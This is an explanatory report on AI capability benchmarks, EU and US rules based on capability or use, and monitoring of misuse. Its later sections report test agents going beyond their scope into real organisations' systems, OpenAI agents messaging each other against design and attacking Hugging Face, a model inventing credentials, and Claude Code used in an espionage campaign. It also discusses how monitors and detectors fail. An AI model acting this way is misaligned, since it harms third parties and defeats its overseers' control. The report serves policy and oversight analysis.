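Each GDPval task fully describes what to do and where to find the information. Workers often have to find this out for themselves. When the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that require using a company's own software, knowing a lot that nobody has written down, or talking to other people, such as when a bookkeeper has to ask a colleague why a customer paid twice.

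Checking the work removes most of the speed advantage as well. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times as fast as the experts said they would take by hand. An expert needed 109 minutes on average to assess a result, however, and the work took 404 minutes by hand. GPT-5's work beat the professional's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes everything else, the average time per task is

5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

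where the first five minutes are the model's own time. The 90-fold advantage becomes a saving of about 11%. With the older GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the same procedure takes about 15% longer than doing the work by hand.

This calculation underrates the model by assuming that people always start again when its work is worse than a professional's. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, they most often rated it acceptable but not as good. But the calculation also overrates the model by leaving out the harm from catastrophic failures. The experts put about 3% of the failures in this category, which includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud.

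The same study shows that a test can overstate a model's usefulness while understating its ability. Black squares spoiled more than half of the PDFs GPT-5 produced. Prompting the model to inspect its files before submitting them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Companies have since replaced all of the models in the study, and newer ones work through the tasks as agents. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per GDPval task at maximum effort and Claude Fable 5.1 took 60. The tasks are just as tidy for these stronger models, so the test can still overstate their usefulness.

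Programming benchmarks have a similar weakness. METR (2026) asked software project maintainers to judge code changes that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test SWE-bench. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. At that rate, a score of 60% would mean that only about 30% of the changes were ready to use. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit. Scores on this benchmark may also be inflated by *contamination*, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives growing contamination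 as a reason to switch to another test.

### Six days to answer a research question

Nobody can write an automatic test for whether a piece of research is original and worthwhile. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore asked scientists to grade agents' work on questions the scientists had just studied themselves. The questions came from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the agents couldn't find the answers online because the papers were unpublished. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit and further credit for experiments.

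Both results were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One grader called the experiments "bizarre". The other objected that the agent had tried a few methods, failed, and concluded that no such method could work.

The agents did all of the engineering, which included repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' weakness was judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both used less than half of their API budget, so a larger one would probably have made little difference. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of changing the research.

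The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and saw similar failures. That makes it less likely that one bad harness caused them, but two research questions are a small sample. The graders knew AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents knew they were being evaluated. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, had also argued publicly that AI will transform work slowly, although they released the reviews and many of the materials so that others could disagree.

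It isn't clear how much this matters for the speed of AI development. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving a measurable score, which agents already do well. An agent that can't write a publishable paper might still make training much cheaper.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

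The most direct way to find out whether an ability is useful is to compare how people work with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, run in early 2025 with 16 programmers working on software projects they knew well. This is the METR trial that The National used in its case for slower AI development. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI.

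Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The models already did well on programming benchmarks, but those tests mostly used self-contained problems. Becker and colleagues studied programmers with an average of five years' experience on their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for changes. They warned that AI might still speed up other programmers, and that later models might help even in the same setting.

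METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that the original group took 18% less time with AI and the new group 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

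Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to two hours each and doesn't help with the rest, so it saves her 40 of 100 hours. If she submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't help with, because she doesn't want to spend ten hours doing each of the others by hand, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its new figures probably understate how much AI helps. The 19% slowdown was a good measurement of one group using early 2025 tools, but it is a poor guide to programming in late 2026.

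Surveys don't require people who are willing to work without AI, but they again rely on people's own estimates. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, and the technology publisher O'Reilly reports that they answered 1.4 to 2 times as much. Asking about value makes sense because AI may lead someone to build a useful chart that she would never have made by hand. But the programmers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had saved them time, so these answers could be far too high.

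### What a useful report would state

AISI provides a good example of a capability claim. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing a cyber task that takes an expert 16 minutes, provided that the task resembles those in AISI's tests and the model works in the same setup with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Readers learn the kind of task, the effort and the success rate, and are warned not to apply the figure to everything.

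A full report would also describe the harness, including what the model could read and change, and the state of any safeguards. The public version of a model may refuse to attack a network when a version without the same restrictions would agree. AISI's post on Mythos Preview doesn't mention whether any safeguards were active, which matters for judging what an ordinary customer could make the model do.

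The right harness and effort depend on who will read the report, and one score can't serve both a safety evaluator and an accounting firm. The evaluator needs to know the most a determined person could get out of the model, so the test should use the best tools available and many attempts. The firm needs to know how often the model gets the job right with the tools the firm has, and how long its staff will spend checking.

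These results should be reported alongside figures on actual use, which show how often the tested conditions occur. The figures should be broken down by what the model was able to do, as well as by topic. Suppose a company has a million sessions a day. In 99% of them, people want help with emails and other short texts, and in the other 1% the model runs as an agent with network access. The agents would barely show up in a chart of topics, even though there would be 10,000 such sessions every day.

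## Should rules follow what a system can do or what it is used for?

A law on AI can base duties on what a system is used for or on what its underlying model can do. If duties depend on use, software that shortens emails is lightly regulated even when its model could attack a corporate network. If they depend on capability, the model's developer has heavy duties even when nearly every customer uses it for email. The European Union's AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026.

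### Two tracks in one law

The Act distinguishes a *model*, the trained program, from a *system*, the product built around it. GPT-6 Astra is a model, while ChatGPT and a recruitment program that sends CVs to Astra through the API are both systems. The *provider* of a system is the company that develops it and puts it on the market, and the *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its work.

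One track covers systems, which are high-risk if they are safety components of certain regulated products or if their *intended purpose* is listed in Annex III. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents show what that use is.

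A system isn't high-risk merely because it can do something on the list. The European Commission gives the example of software that compares bids for a contract. The software isn't high-risk just because it is "theoretically capable" of assessing a bid from a self-employed person, provided that it assesses the bid and not the person.

Some systems in the listed areas are exempt because they do too little to affect anyone's prospects. The European Commission's *Article 6* page gives four grounds for exemption, including that the system only performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment that somebody else makes. A system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates them using their personal data, is never exempt.

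The other track covers general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model poses *systemic risk* if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes it does if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers often estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters by its training tokens, then by six. By that estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations on 15 trillion tokens, just below the threshold, and 1.2 × 10²⁵ on 20 trillion, just above it.

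Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and tampering. These lists come from *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, a page by Nemko Digital, which sells certification.

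The law treats the number of operations as only a stand-in for ability. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the threshold as an initial way to capture the most advanced models. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a provider whose model is above the threshold can try to show that it isn't dangerous. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

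Both corrections are necessary because training is only one source of ability. A better harness can raise a model's score without more training, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less computation.

### From emails to job applicants

Suppose a firm uses an assistant built on a model trained well above the threshold. The firm starts by using it for internal emails, and then the personnel department gives it more and more tasks. All but the first of the classifications below follow examples in the Commission's draft.

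| What the firm uses the model for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening internal emails | No | The use isn't on the list |
| Thanking applicants by name for applying | No | Narrow procedural task |
| Sorting CVs into a database that recruiters can search | No | Limited function, no real effect on who gets the job |
| Writing a job description from a recruiter's list of requirements | No | Narrow procedural task |
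| Choosing the requirements itself and scoring CVs against them | Yes | It evaluates candidates |
| Ranking applicants for interview | Yes | It influences who gets the job |

The model may be equally capable in all six rows, and the email task could well be harder than the CV task. The developer's duties as provider of a systemic-risk model are also the same in every row, because they depend on the model rather than on this customer.

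The firm can't avoid the classification in the last two rows by having a person approve the ranking. The Commission holds that human involvement doesn't change what a system is for, and that the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. The Commission would also assess three models together if one extracts each applicant's experience, a second scores it and a third sorts the scores. This matters for firms that route the steps of an agent's work to different models, since each step on its own might look like a clerical task.

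Whether a use is high-risk also depends on who is using the model. An applicant can ask the same model to compare her CV with the advertisement and suggest improvements, and this falls outside the high-risk category, even though the comparison may be almost identical to the one the employer's system makes. The employer never sees the model's advice to her, so it cannot use that advice to turn her down.

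### Who becomes the provider?

If the firm buys a product made for ranking applicants, the vendor is the provider. The vendor must document how the product works, manage its risks, check that it meets the legal requirements and register it in an EU database before selling it. The firm is a deployer, with lighter duties such as telling applicants about the AI and putting a competent person in charge of oversight. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) lists both sets of duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #22* adds that employers must use the provider's information in any data protection assessment the law requires. Some deployers, such as public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a template for this assessment that the Commission put out for comment in November.

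Instead of buying a product, a personnel officer may give 200 CVs to the general assistant she already has and ask for the best ten. If the assistant's maker had not intended it for such work, the firm has changed its purpose and made it high-risk. Under *Article 25*, in the European Commission's current text, the firm then becomes the provider and takes on the vendor's duties, including documenting a system whose workings it can't see. Data Protection Report gives CV sifting with a general-purpose tool as an example.

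The assistant's original maker stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by handing over enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. It is free of this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system. Another paragraph of the same article requires a supplier and the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the help the provider needs. It isn't obvious what the provider could demand under that paragraph if its supplier had forbidden the use.

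The maker might also have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The Commission's draft proposes to treat a general-purpose system as intended for high-risk uses if the maker presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the maker's advertisements show recruiters using the system. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reads this as a presumption against makers of broadly marketed AI and thinks it may be hard to overcome, since many of them promote their products for recruitment and legal research.

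A software company's marketing material may therefore determine whether the company or its customer has to do the paperwork. The draft also makes a test that was supposed to be about purpose depend partly on ability, because the presumption applies in particular where the system's abilities make a high-risk use feasible and foreseeable. A narrow email tool can't rank applicants, so its maker's intentions about that use don't matter, but a frontier model can serve so many of the listed high-risk uses that its maker has to rule them out one by one.

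Becoming the provider of a *model* is much harder. The test, discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), is whether the modification uses at least a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means at least 10²⁵ more. A firm that adjusts a model to its past hiring decisions will use a tiny fraction of this, so although it can quickly become the provider of a high-risk system, it will almost certainly never be responsible for the model's wider dangers.

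### When the duties apply

The EU AI Act's high-risk duties for Annex III uses, including recruitment, start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The Annex III duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the amending law that postponed them, which took effect six days before that date. Until December 2027, an employer that uses AI to rank applicants has none of the Act's high-risk duties, though discrimination and data protection law already applies.

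The delay came partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

The rules for models are further along. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission first used its powers later that month, when it demanded information on safety, security and copyright. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak's (2026) *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

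The newest rule concerns what systems produce. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives a maximum company fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

### Thresholds in American law and company policy

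Several American states, including California, New York and Illinois, have rules for developers of large models that apply regardless of what customers use the models for. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its fullest duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and what they do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

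California leaves each company to decide which abilities count as dangerous, and the large companies had begun doing so before the law required it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open new ones. OpenAI committed to having sufficient safeguards before releasing a High model, and to having them during development as well for a Critical model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also bases precautions on what a model is able to do.

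These company thresholds describe danger more directly than a count of operations. But the company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and loses sales if the model crosses it. California's law can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but a developer risks more penalties by writing a cautious framework than a vague one.

### Abilities held back on purpose

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. If an engineer at the mail company asks the public version to break into the company's own servers to find security holes before an attacker does, it refuses, even though her request is legitimate and the model may well be able to do it.

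Developers have therefore deliberately created some of the gap between what frontier models can do and what people do with them, and that part is not a failure of adoption.

Anthropic has released a single model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Only Fable is on the ordinary price list. Splitting a model this way lets a developer sell to people who want emails and code without giving all of them the abilities it is worried about. The European threshold is based on the number of operations used to train the model, so the split doesn't affect it.

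Holding an ability back also keeps it from people who would use it for defence. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* describes a hearing where Greenberg, speaking for Anthropic, told members of the European Parliament that organisations in one of its security programmes had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the first month. Firms outside such a programme must wait for others to find and fix the flaws in the software they use. Greenberg also expected competitors to have models with similar abilities within months. If he is right, a restricted release mostly gives people time to fix vulnerabilities, and its value depends on how many they fix before the next such model arrives.

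Regulators can also lack access to powerful systems. In the spring of 2026, European officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos but had no power to require it. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

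### Models at work before release

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. Its staff may then have the strongest system in existence, with fewer restrictions than any customer will get. Rules that take effect only when a model is sold don't cover this internal use.

A system can be dangerous even when its intended purpose is not classed as high-risk. During an OpenAI test, agents running on two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. More than 700 agents took part, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The intended purpose was testing, which no list of high-risk uses includes.

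Even the model track may not cover such cases. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. An attack on a real company by an unreleased model during a test may well be exempt.

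In November Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described the matter as at an earlier stage. She told ECO that the Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe, and that formal investigations could follow. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and companies didn't always know what their own agents were doing.

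California's rules explicitly cover internal use. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models in-house, but the state still gets only the company's account.

### The argument from use

People who want rules to follow use can reason like this:

1. A model harms someone only when a person or a program acts on its output in a particular setting.
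2. How bad the harm can be depends mostly on the setting.
3. Most settings are mild.
4. Heavy duties cost about as much in a mild setting as in a serious one.

If all four hold, heavy duties belong only in the settings where serious harm is likely.

There are good reasons to base rules on what a system is used for. Comparing two short texts has much higher stakes when they are a CV and a job advertisement than when they are recipes. Even a weak model can do great damage in a serious setting. A crude scoring program that marks people down for a gap in employment could keep thousands of parents out of work, though training it might have taken a millionth of the computation set as Europe's threshold. A law that covered only frontier models would not apply to it.

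The mail company that summarises ten million emails a day illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose the law required a person to spend ten seconds on each summary. That would take about 27,800 hours of work a day and cost $1.67 million at $60 an hour, 11 times what the company would pay to run every email through GPT-6 Astra. The company would drop the feature, and its customers would read their own emails. Having a recruiter spend five minutes on each of 200 ranked applicants would cost $1,000 at the same rate, which is reasonable for a decision that matters to all of them.

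But duties on a model don't have to work this way. If a developer spends $50 million on testing and securing a model that goes on to answer 100 billion requests, the cost is a twentieth of a cent per request. A start-up that spent the same amount on a model that answered 100 million requests would pay 50 cents per request, which is a good reason for a revenue threshold like California's. The safeguards' mistakes, however, increase with the number of requests. A filter that wrongly refuses one request in 1,000 would fail 10,000 of the mail company's customers every day.

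Those who prefer rules based on capability can accept that most settings are low-risk and still reject rules based on use, because average harm depends on severity as well as frequency. If one session in ten million helps somebody do $100 million of damage and the rest are harmless, the expected harm is $10 per session, far more than the price of an email summary. They can also accept that all harm happens in some setting, but point out that an attacker chooses the setting and has no reason to disclose it.

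### The argument from capability

The opposing argument starts from the model:

1. Some models can do severe damage if somebody directs them to.
2. Turning a model from a mild use to a harmful one takes new instructions and perhaps a new harness, but no new model.
3. The people who do this, including anyone who steals a model, won't keep to its intended purpose.
4. Authorities can't write rules for each new misuse quickly enough, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it.

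Protection therefore has to come from the developer, and before the model is out of its hands.

AISI's simulated attacks support the first premise, at least for small and weakly defended networks. The European timetable supports the fourth. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's rules for recruitment software will apply at the end of 2027. The Commission can add uses to the list, and the Act provides for a review every year, but if task length kept doubling every 3.6 months, as reported for recent models, AI would be able to complete tasks ten times as long by the next review. The ban on sexual images came more than two years after the Act, in response to a misuse that the first version didn't prohibit.

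Defenders of use-based rules can reply that a capable model usually isn't enough to cause severe harm, because an attacker also needs access, targets and a way to profit. Hacking and fraud were crimes long before AI, so lawmakers don't have to start from nothing when someone finds a new method. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people adopt new technology slowly. If criminals do too, lawmakers have more time than the capability curves suggest, but that is doubtful because criminals don't wait for legal approval.

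The better objection to rules based on capability is that nobody knows quite where to draw the line. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ran from 11 hours to over 270, depending on how it counted cheating. If the law had imposed duties on models with a horizon above 40 hours, OpenAI and the regulator could each have cited METR for opposite conclusions. Counting training operations avoids that dispute because they are easier to measure, but the count is less relevant. Outsiders also have to take much of the evidence on trust. Uuk reports on an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, complain that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to check them.

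A developer also knows very little about the setting in which its system is used. Someone who asks for code to exploit a flaw in a server may own the server or plan to attack it. The developer can refuse all such requests, which leaves defenders without help, or accept them all and help attackers too. The organisation where the request originates often knows whether the sender is a defender or an attacker.

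### Which party can a rule reach?

The two sides mostly have different harms in mind. When an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, the employer is easy to find, has money and a reputation to lose, and usually wants to obey the law. A rejected applicant can complain. The employer also controls important parts of the process, such as which data the system sees and who reads the ranking. It therefore makes sense to put duties on the employer and its software supplier. Testing the underlying model for hacking skill would not help the applicant.

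Someone who uses an AI system for a cyberattack is very unlikely to complete a risk assessment. The duty has to fall on the developer, the only party in the chain that is both able to reduce the danger and likely to comply. It also has to start early enough to cover theft and internal tests. If the model's weights are already public, even the developer can do little, and any remaining protection depends on whoever runs the network under attack.

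That is a good reason to have both kinds of rule and to place each duty on a party that can carry it out. Europe's design roughly follows this principle, but general-purpose assistants are hard to fit into it. If the maker lists recruitment as a use in its brochure, the Commission's draft would make the whole assistant high-risk, and the full set of high-risk duties would apply to the system the firm uses to summarize emails. If the maker excludes recruitment in all its materials, some personnel officers will use the assistant for it anyway. Their employers will then become providers, but the duty to cooperate will give them no right to the maker's documentation.

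The maker could avoid both results by selling a separate recruitment product, with its own tests and paperwork, and making the general assistant decline to rank applicants. The assistant would then refuse a job it could easily do, this time because of a rule about use.

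## How does narrow use affect the monitoring of powerful systems?

A product built only for recruitment would be easier to regulate than a general assistant, and easier to monitor even if both used the same model. Its users repeat a few tasks, so any other use stands out. A general assistant receives millions of harmless requests of every kind, which make the few harmful ones hard to find.

### Ten harmful conversations in ten million

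Suppose people have ten million conversations with a general assistant in a day, and ten of them are harmful. The developer runs a detector that catches 99% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches nearly all of the ten, but it also flags

9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 harmless conversations.

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, reviewing a day's flags takes about 834 hours and costs $50,000 at $60 an hour. The developer can't skip the review and ban everyone flagged, because that would ban about 1,000 innocent people for each guilty one.

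Write *b* for the share of conversations that are harmful (the *base rate*), *s* for the share of harmful ones the detector catches and *f* for the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are correct is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When harm is this rare, improving the catch rate, *s*, barely changes the share of flags that are correct. Raising *s* from 99% to 100% leaves that share at about one in 1,000, while cutting the false-flag rate, *f*, to a tenth of its value raises it to about one in 100. For half the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall to about one in a million. By the rule of three, the developer would need three million harmless conversations without a false flag to be confident that *f* was that low.

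A second detector could recheck the flagged conversations. If it wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless ones, only about 100 false alarms would be left, assuming that the two detectors' mistakes were unrelated. But the second detector might repeat the first one's mistakes. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio* that Anthropic's detectors repeatedly flagged the same kinds of harmless conversation, including CV advice, security-related programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

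Counting flags by account helps more. Suppose a million accounts have ten conversations each, and the only ten harmful conversations all come from one account. If the developer reviews only accounts with at least three flags, it will almost certainly catch the harmful account, and it should have to review an innocent one only about every eight days. In practice it will review more innocent accounts, because a security engineer or a frequent Dungeons & Dragons player will collect flags every day. The method also misses anyone who needs only one harmful conversation.

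### What an email summariser never does

An email summariser reads a message and returns a shorter one, and it never needs to contact an outside address. A few lines of ordinary software can record every attempt to do so without interpreting the conversation.

Suppose that in a day of ten million summaries, a software fault causes one such attempt and a real problem causes another. Half the alerts then point to a real problem, compared with one in 1,000 for the general assistant, and the company can investigate both. A single attempt is informative because normal operation almost never produces one.

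Anthropic applies a similar rule to its own tests, many of which should have no internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape it or unexpectedly get internet access. When the detector finds this behavior, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

The advantage lasts only while the product stays narrow. If the mail company adds a feature that opens links to show a preview, the summariser might contact 200,000 addresses a day, and one suspicious contact would no longer stand out. Watching for outside contact also misses harm in the summary itself, such as leaving out a threat to sue or presenting a fraudster's phone number as the bank's.

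### Studying use without reading conversations

A detector finds only what its developer thought to look for. To discover unexpected uses, somebody has to look at the conversations more broadly, but reading them would invade users' privacy and take far too long. Anthropic built Clio to study use in aggregate instead, in these steps:

1. A language model describes each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
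2. Software turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the conversations that are close together.
3. A model gives each group a title and a summary, again without private details.
4. Clio discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any summary that still contains private information.
5. Clio sorts the remaining groups into broader categories, which staff can browse.

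The studies of how people use ChatGPT sorted messages into topics that researchers had chosen in advance. Clio forms its groups from the conversations themselves, so it can include uses nobody had listed. On almost 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that rate, ten million would cost about $4,900, a tenth of the cost of reviewing the false alarms in the earlier example.

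Clio can also reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them.

Clio would be much worse at finding the ten harmful conversations in ten million. If Anthropic analysed a random tenth of the conversations, there would be a 35% chance that the sample contained none of the harmful ones. Any that did appear would probably form a group too small for Clio to keep. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information might leak from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size.

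A harmful conversation in a large group is hard to detect from the group's average score. Clio can score conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they are, but one conversation with a score of 5 among 19,999 with a score of 1 raises the average only to 1.0002. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio's minimum cluster size protects the privacy of small groups of people, but it also removes rare events from the results. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops this minimum and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts. Small patterns are then easier to find, but the people whose conversations Clio analyses this way have less privacy.

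### Espionage with a programming tool

Harmful use of a general product can be both rare and serious. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes to be Chinese state-sponsored used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

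Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploring a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

Many people legitimately use Claude Code to test their own companies' security, so an attack can resemble ordinary work. Each task in this campaign looked legitimate on its own, but as in the account example, the weak signals were much stronger together. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because the activity was sustained, with thousands of requests at its peak and several every second.

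This kind of detection comes late. Some intrusions had already succeeded, and Anthropic needed another ten days to work out the full extent of the operation. Such detection also offers little protection against harm that takes only a few requests.

Like the bookkeeper who checks an agent's work, the attackers had to verify Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including credentials that didn't work. A more reliable model would have saved the attackers time too.

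Nearly all public knowledge of the campaign comes from Anthropic, which can see only how people use Claude. Anthropic also used the case to argue that defenders need Claude's abilities, so it has a commercial interest in how people interpret the case. Nobody outside the company can tell how many similar campaigns it missed. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity. It missed about 200 such accounts if it caught 80% of them, and about 7,500 if it caught 10%.

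The same way of working has since spread to every kind of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, but warns that these are the most notable ones and can't show how common misuse is. All but one involved only Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception involved a stronger Fable or Mythos-class model and was an illicit attempt at *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers.

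Mythos has few users and the strongest models have extra safeguards, which may explain why they hardly appear in the cases. But the cases show that a weaker model can be enough for serious crime. A developer that monitored only its most powerful model would have missed almost all of these cases.

### Agents that went outside their tests

In 2026 developers also discovered harmful actions that no user had asked for. Agents taking security tests had gone beyond their assigned scope and reached the systems of real organisations. Several of these incidents went unnoticed for weeks or months, although they should have been obvious in a use as narrow as a test, which has one task and an environment that is meant to be closed.

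Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, across three incidents, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. That is one run in 23,500, about 40 times the base rate in the conversation example. The same detector would have flagged about 141 harmless runs along with the six, few enough for a small team to check.

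The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic didn't begin its review until 23 July. It had identified all three incidents by the next day, so they weren't hard to find once people searched for something specific, in this case internet access where there should have been none. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the test logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed the incidents either.

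Anthropic later ran a much larger search and found four incidents, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A detector with a 0.1% false alarm rate would have raised 481,000 false alarms on that many transcripts, so monitoring at this scale needs a much more exact detection rule, even in a narrow setting.

OpenAI's problem in the attack on Hugging Face was different, because the behaviour wasn't rare. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at least 1% of them did this.

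An unusual event is useful as a warning only if it is reported to someone who understands it and can stop the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand what this meant, and the tests resumed. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

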